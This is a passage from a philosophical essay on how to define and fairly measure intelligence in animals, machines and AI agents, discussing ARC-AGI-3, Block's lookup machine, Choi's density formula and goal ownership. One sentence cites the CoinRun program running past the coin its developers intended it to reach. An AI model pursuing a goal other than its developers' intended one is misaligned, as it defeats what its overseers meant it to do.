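Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, because otherwise the developers may have solved them instead of the system.

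Evolution does for an animal what developers do for a program. It supplied the headless frog's solution of using its second foot, much as a programmer supplies a rule for unreadable files. But Chollet doesn't think evolution can supply much. He calls it an extremely "low-bandwidth" channel, which passes on only information that affected survival and stayed true for a long time. For people, he relies on the Core Knowledge theory, according to which babies are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry. Other animals largely share these assumptions.

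Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, similarly thinks the genome has room only for general principles of wiring. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. An AI model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 270 times as much.

Size is a poor measure of the work behind a result, so this comparison doesn't settle which side had more preparation. Over hundreds of millions of years, variants arose in enormous numbers of animals, and very few survived. A critic who counts only what the genome retained, but every sentence a model trained on, is using two different measures. Counting trials on both sides would be more consistent, but there is no obvious way to weigh a tadpole that died young against a paragraph of text.

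A more practical approach is to choose obstacles that neither evolution nor training prepared the system for. This is hard because a new obstacle can have a familiar effect. Flatworms have presumably never been exposed to barium, but it disrupts the voltage of their cells, and their cells must often have had the wrong voltage for other reasons.

Chollet (2026) took this approach with ARC-AGI-3, whose games avoid language and assume only Core Knowledge. This makes the assumed preparation explicit, but test-takers are still not equally prepared, since a language model has also read a great deal about other games. A strict application of his 2019 rules might exclude language models, because he wanted to keep out systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes. Still, the best models' scores on games he designed to be unfamiliar are strong evidence that deep-learning systems are no longer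 limited to situations close to their training data, as he wrote they were in 2019.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

A system can also fail because the test doesn't suit it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when tested. Babies stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. Yet they drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about where they will land. That could suggest they know nothing about gravity, but they apparently drop the toys because they have poor control of their hands.

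Firestone recommends three ways of making a comparison "species-fair".

- *Give the machine human limits.* Researchers altered a picture of a cat until image-recognition programs took it for a dog, even when the programs saw it through a simulated retina. People who glimpsed the picture also tended to see a dog.
- *Give people the machine's limits.* A program classified a meaningless striped pattern as a crossword puzzle, which looks absurd until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
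- *Fit the task to the creature.* Psychologists who study reward give rodents water or cocaine, children stickers and adults money. Offering dollars to a rat would be equal treatment, but it would reveal nothing about how rats learn.

The programs in these examples are very old, but the advice still applies. James's criterion automatically meets the third recommendation, because each system is judged by an end that suits it. A frog needs air and a slime mould needs sugar, so neither has to be motivated to solve a puzzle.

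The other two concern results that looked like differences in ability. A Pong program that received the ball's height but not the paddle's may have played badly because it lacked information. EconoTimes (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different test setups. The higher score seems the better guide to what the system can do, since it kept its memory in that setup, as human players do during the test.

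A sympathetic researcher could excuse any failure by blaming a limit other than the ability being tested. Firestone answers that removing such a limit sometimes confirms a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

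A fair adjustment must also let the system show an ability without doing the task for it. Suppose someone says that James's iron filings are merely bad at moving, and shakes the card until a filing bounces over the edge and reaches the magnet. The filing still hasn't found a way around the card, because the shaking moved it there.

Buckner warns about a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*, which means judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human performance. Experimenters have compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and treated the difference in scores as a difference between species.

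Buckner argues that people make a similar mistake when they complain that AI systems need far more examples than humans. People would ordinarily count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, although human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in that time, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He thinks tens of thousands would be a fair count. Adults who learn to draw an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once have had years of practice with other letters.

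His count is probably generous, because two views of a toy a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and offer less to learn from than views of two different toys. But the same is true of successive video frames, and a developer who trains a program on video may well count every frame. Either way of counting is acceptable if it is used for both sides.

Buckner acknowledges that the opposite bias, anthropomorphism, also exists. This is the habit of reading human thoughts into animals, and comparative psychologists have guarded against it for much longer. James may have come close to it when he described a headless frog that paused "as if for deliberation".

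### A machine that looks everything up

Even a fair test of behaviour might give the wrong answer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of that length in which one party's replies all make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search with the whole exchange so far.

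Block wrote that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He argued that the same method could control a robot, since a robot with limited senses has only a finite number of possible inputs in a given time. Such a robot could store a detour for every possible wall, so it would also pass James's test every time.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This doesn't restrict intelligence to brains. He accepted that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be intelligent, and ruled out only certain processes, such as looking up the answer.

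One reply is that intelligence requires compact general rules. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this into a formula:

intelligence density = log₂ *N* / *C*.

*N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. *C* is the length in bits of the system's full description.

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is (log₂ 100)/700, or about 0.01. Extending the table to larger numbers adds far more to *C* than to log₂ *N*, so the density falls towards zero. The rules of long multiplication stay the same length however long the numbers are, so their density grows without limit. Choi says only the second system *knows* multiplication.

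Block's machine does extremely badly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words. If each needs a stored reply of about 1,300 bits, the density is

1,300 / (1,300 × 10⁴⁰⁰) = 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build it.

Choi's measure also helps explain why the frog's spinal cord, which adjusts one movement to suit many targets, isn't just a small version of Block's machine. The measure gives rocks and rivers a density near zero, because almost everything they do can be predicted from the rest of their behavior.

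But a compact rule can be stupid. A program that repeats whatever someone types has a very short description and an unlimited number of different outputs. If the task is to repeat things, every output is correct, and the program's density grows without limit, just as it does for long multiplication. The formula excludes the giant table but does not identify which of the remaining systems are intelligent.

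Some writers see no need to exclude the table. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, allows systems that rely on memorization or exhaustive lists to count as intelligent if their outputs are good enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, counts against it.

Block's argument works against a definition of intelligence, because a definition has to cover imaginary machines too, but it is a much weaker objection to using James's criterion as a practical test. Any real machine has limited storage, so an experimenter can keep inventing obstacles until a stored list of responses runs out. A system that keeps overcoming them almost certainly has general rules of some kind.

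### Does a machine have goals of its own?

According to one tradition in the philosophy of biology, only systems that maintain themselves have ends of their own. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) defends a version that draws on the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A candle flame helps keep itself burning, but it can't change what it does when conditions get worse, whereas a bacterium can tumble and set off in a new direction. If the bacterium fails to keep itself going, it falls apart, so the difference between success and failure doesn't depend on any observer.

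On this view, a thermostat or a language-model agent has only the goals that people give it. Hinrichs and colleagues add that someone can pause a simulation indefinitely without loss, whereas a system that depends on a constant flow of energy disintegrates when the flow stops. They argue that clouds of charged dust in a plasma, a gas of ions and electrons, can also meet the basic physical conditions, though they don't claim that the dust is alive. In the laboratory, the plasma also depends on an external voltage.

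Functionalists answer that the origin of an end doesn't matter once it guides behaviour. Block similarly wrote that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence belongs to the machine, just as people's intelligence belongs to them even if they owe most of it to their parents. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, asks why trial and error by mutation and selection should be the only way to make minds. A frog didn't choose to need air, either. And the CoinRun program wasn't simply borrowing its developers' goal, because they wanted it to get the coin and it ran past it.

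The argument that a program has nothing at stake because it can be paused without harm is weaker than it looks. North American wood frogs survive the winter with their hearts stopped and much of the water in their bodies frozen, and clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years. By the same reasoning, these frogs would have nothing at stake. Defenders of the argument could reply that the frog's stakes are only suspended until spring, but a paused program's stakes might also be suspended until it resumes.

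Critics of the comparison have a better argument about what happens while the system is running. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food dies, but an agent that fails at a puzzle is in the same condition as before. This is a real difference between organisms and most current AI systems.

Self-maintenance can't explain every goal an organism pursues. Romeo, James's own example, dies because of his attachment to Juliet, and salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. Self-maintenance might explain how creatures came to have goals at all, but some of their goals now work against it. Since organisms can have goals that don't serve their survival, it is harder to say why a program's goal must serve survival to count as a goal.

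I see little need to settle who owns a goal when comparing intelligence. A maze is just as hard whether the player wants the cheese or somebody else wants the player to get it. Ownership matters more when the question is whether failure is bad *for* the system.

### Learning and prediction as alternatives

Given these problems with goals, it might be better to define intelligence without them. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions using four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, scientifically fruitful and simple.

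Chen thinks that defining intelligence as learning efficiency departs too far from ordinary usage. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so by that definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. He also points out that one student may learn faster at first and another later, so it is unclear who is more efficient. The Pong experiments had this problem, since the brain cells led at first and the programs later.

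Another of Chen's objections, that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, is mistaken because Chollet proposed comparing systems after similar amounts of experience. Chollet also said that he was offering a useful definition, not the one true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a sensible middle position. It accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence in the everyday sense, but doubts that intelligence in that sense reduces to efficient learning.

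Defining intelligence as prediction does better by Chen's standards, but it has the odd consequence that two people who both foresee rain are equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella. A weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions and calls the combination the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

The addition is an improvement, but it makes the definition depend on goals again. An umbrella benefits only someone who prefers to stay dry, so anyone who applies Chen's definition has to find out what the system's goals are, as they would with James's.

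The definitions disagree about some simple cases:

| System | James's criterion | Learning efficiency | Prediction and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Passes | Very low; it keeps no record of old solutions | Very low; it predicts nothing |
| Chess master who can't form new memories | Passes | Low | High, at least in chess |
| Weather-forecasting program | Fails; it has no end to pursue | Depends on how it learned | Predicts well but gains nothing |

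The homeostat's blind search is a problem for James's criterion, and the alternatives classify the machine more naturally. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency works poorly for the chess master, who can still find a new plan when an opponent spoils the old one. Ng makes a similar point about a language model with fixed weights, which he says can solve problems but cannot learn. That example is less clear, because such a model can still pick up the rules of a new game from what has happened so far.

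Chollet's definition also has a narrower purpose. He thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, which for AI should be the range of human tasks. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the *longest* route.

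He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a universal scale. This is reasonable for someone building AI systems for people, but a human-centered measure is useless for a flatworm. James's criterion can at least be applied to one, because the goal doesn't have to be one that people share.

### Intelligence and experience

Passing James's criterion shows something about what a system can do, but doesn't settle whether it feels anything. Block's discussion of actors helps to show why: a good enough actor could produce all the behaviour of someone in pain without being in pain. It is much harder to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block went on to argue that his machine does this, but it needs an impossibly large table, while faking pain takes only an ordinary actor.

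Several of the recent definitions leave consciousness out. Ng's example is a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people, though few would call it conscious. Choi calls confusing intelligence with consciousness a persistent problem and defines only intelligence.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that various theories of the function of consciousness imply particular cognitive abilities, and it connects those abilities with general intelligence. James also thought that consciousness has a function, namely to select among possible actions. If a theory of this kind is right, a system's performance is some evidence that it is conscious. But the evidence would depend on which abilities the theory requires, and switching to a second prepared response is unlikely to be enough.

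Hinrichs and colleagues instead hold that, before attributing consciousness to a system, we should ask whether its physical make-up could support the organization that consciousness requires. If that is right, a simulated frog and a living one could score the same on the jar test and still differ in whether they feel short of breath.

Failing James's criterion doesn't show that a system lacks experience, either. A person who is awake but completely paralysed can't get round any obstacle, so the criterion would miss them if used as a test for consciousness. It might well also count a headless frog as conscious when the frog feels nothing.

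The comparison matters more when moral status is in question. Levin asks how people who insist that living things are not machines would judge an eloquent, personable alien visitor who turned out to be shiny, metallic and possibly made by other minds. Would they go by its abilities, its composition or its history? It would be hard to tell such a visitor that a being made of metal can't matter morally. But the alien can do far more than James's criterion requires, so the example doesn't show that meeting the criterion is enough for moral status.

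The homeostat suggests it isn't. It has an end in the sense used here, and Ashby frustrated that end every time he reversed a connection, but nobody thinks he wronged it. People who believe moral status depends on the capacity to suffer can explain this easily, since there is no reason to think the homeostat suffers. People who believe frustrated goals matter in themselves need another explanation. They could say the homeostat's goal is Ashby's and not its own, which makes the argument about self-maintenance important again.

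### What to report

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, write that rigorous comparisons of people and machines on the same task help to support accurate claims about how well the machines do. For James's criterion, a fair report has to state at least five things. Here they are for an artificial and a living case:

| What to state | Agents in ARC-AGI-3 | Flatworms in barium |
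|---|---|---|
| End, and the evidence for it | Completing each level; agents have to work this out | A working head, which the worms also rebuild after other injuries |
| Obstacles | Unfamiliar rules in each game | Blocked potassium channels |
| Preparation | Training data for models; a lifetime of experience for people | Inherited responses to a disturbed voltage |
| Costs | Moves, but also computation | Days to recover, but also deaths |
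| Null model | A player that moves at random | A blind search, with or without keeping partial successes |

A comparison can easily leave out some of the effort a task takes. ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder explains, counts only actions that change the state of the game, not a model's internal reasoning. The scoring also squares the ratio of human moves to the agent's moves, so an agent that needs twice as many moves as the human standard gets a quarter of the credit for a level.

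Counting moves penalizes blind search in the game, but not blind search in the agent's reasoning before it moves. ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally need about as many moves as people do. This result is surprising and impressive, but to judge whether the models are equally efficient in other ways, a reader would also need to know how much computation each level took.

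Whether the comparison is fair also depends on the standard used. ARC-AGI-3 originally used the second-best of ten first-time players for each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, however well somebody played afterwards, so a standard that strict partly measures luck. Comparing an agent with a good human player also doesn't show how much better the agent does than chance. Publishing a random player's score next to the human one would provide that null model and would take very little work.
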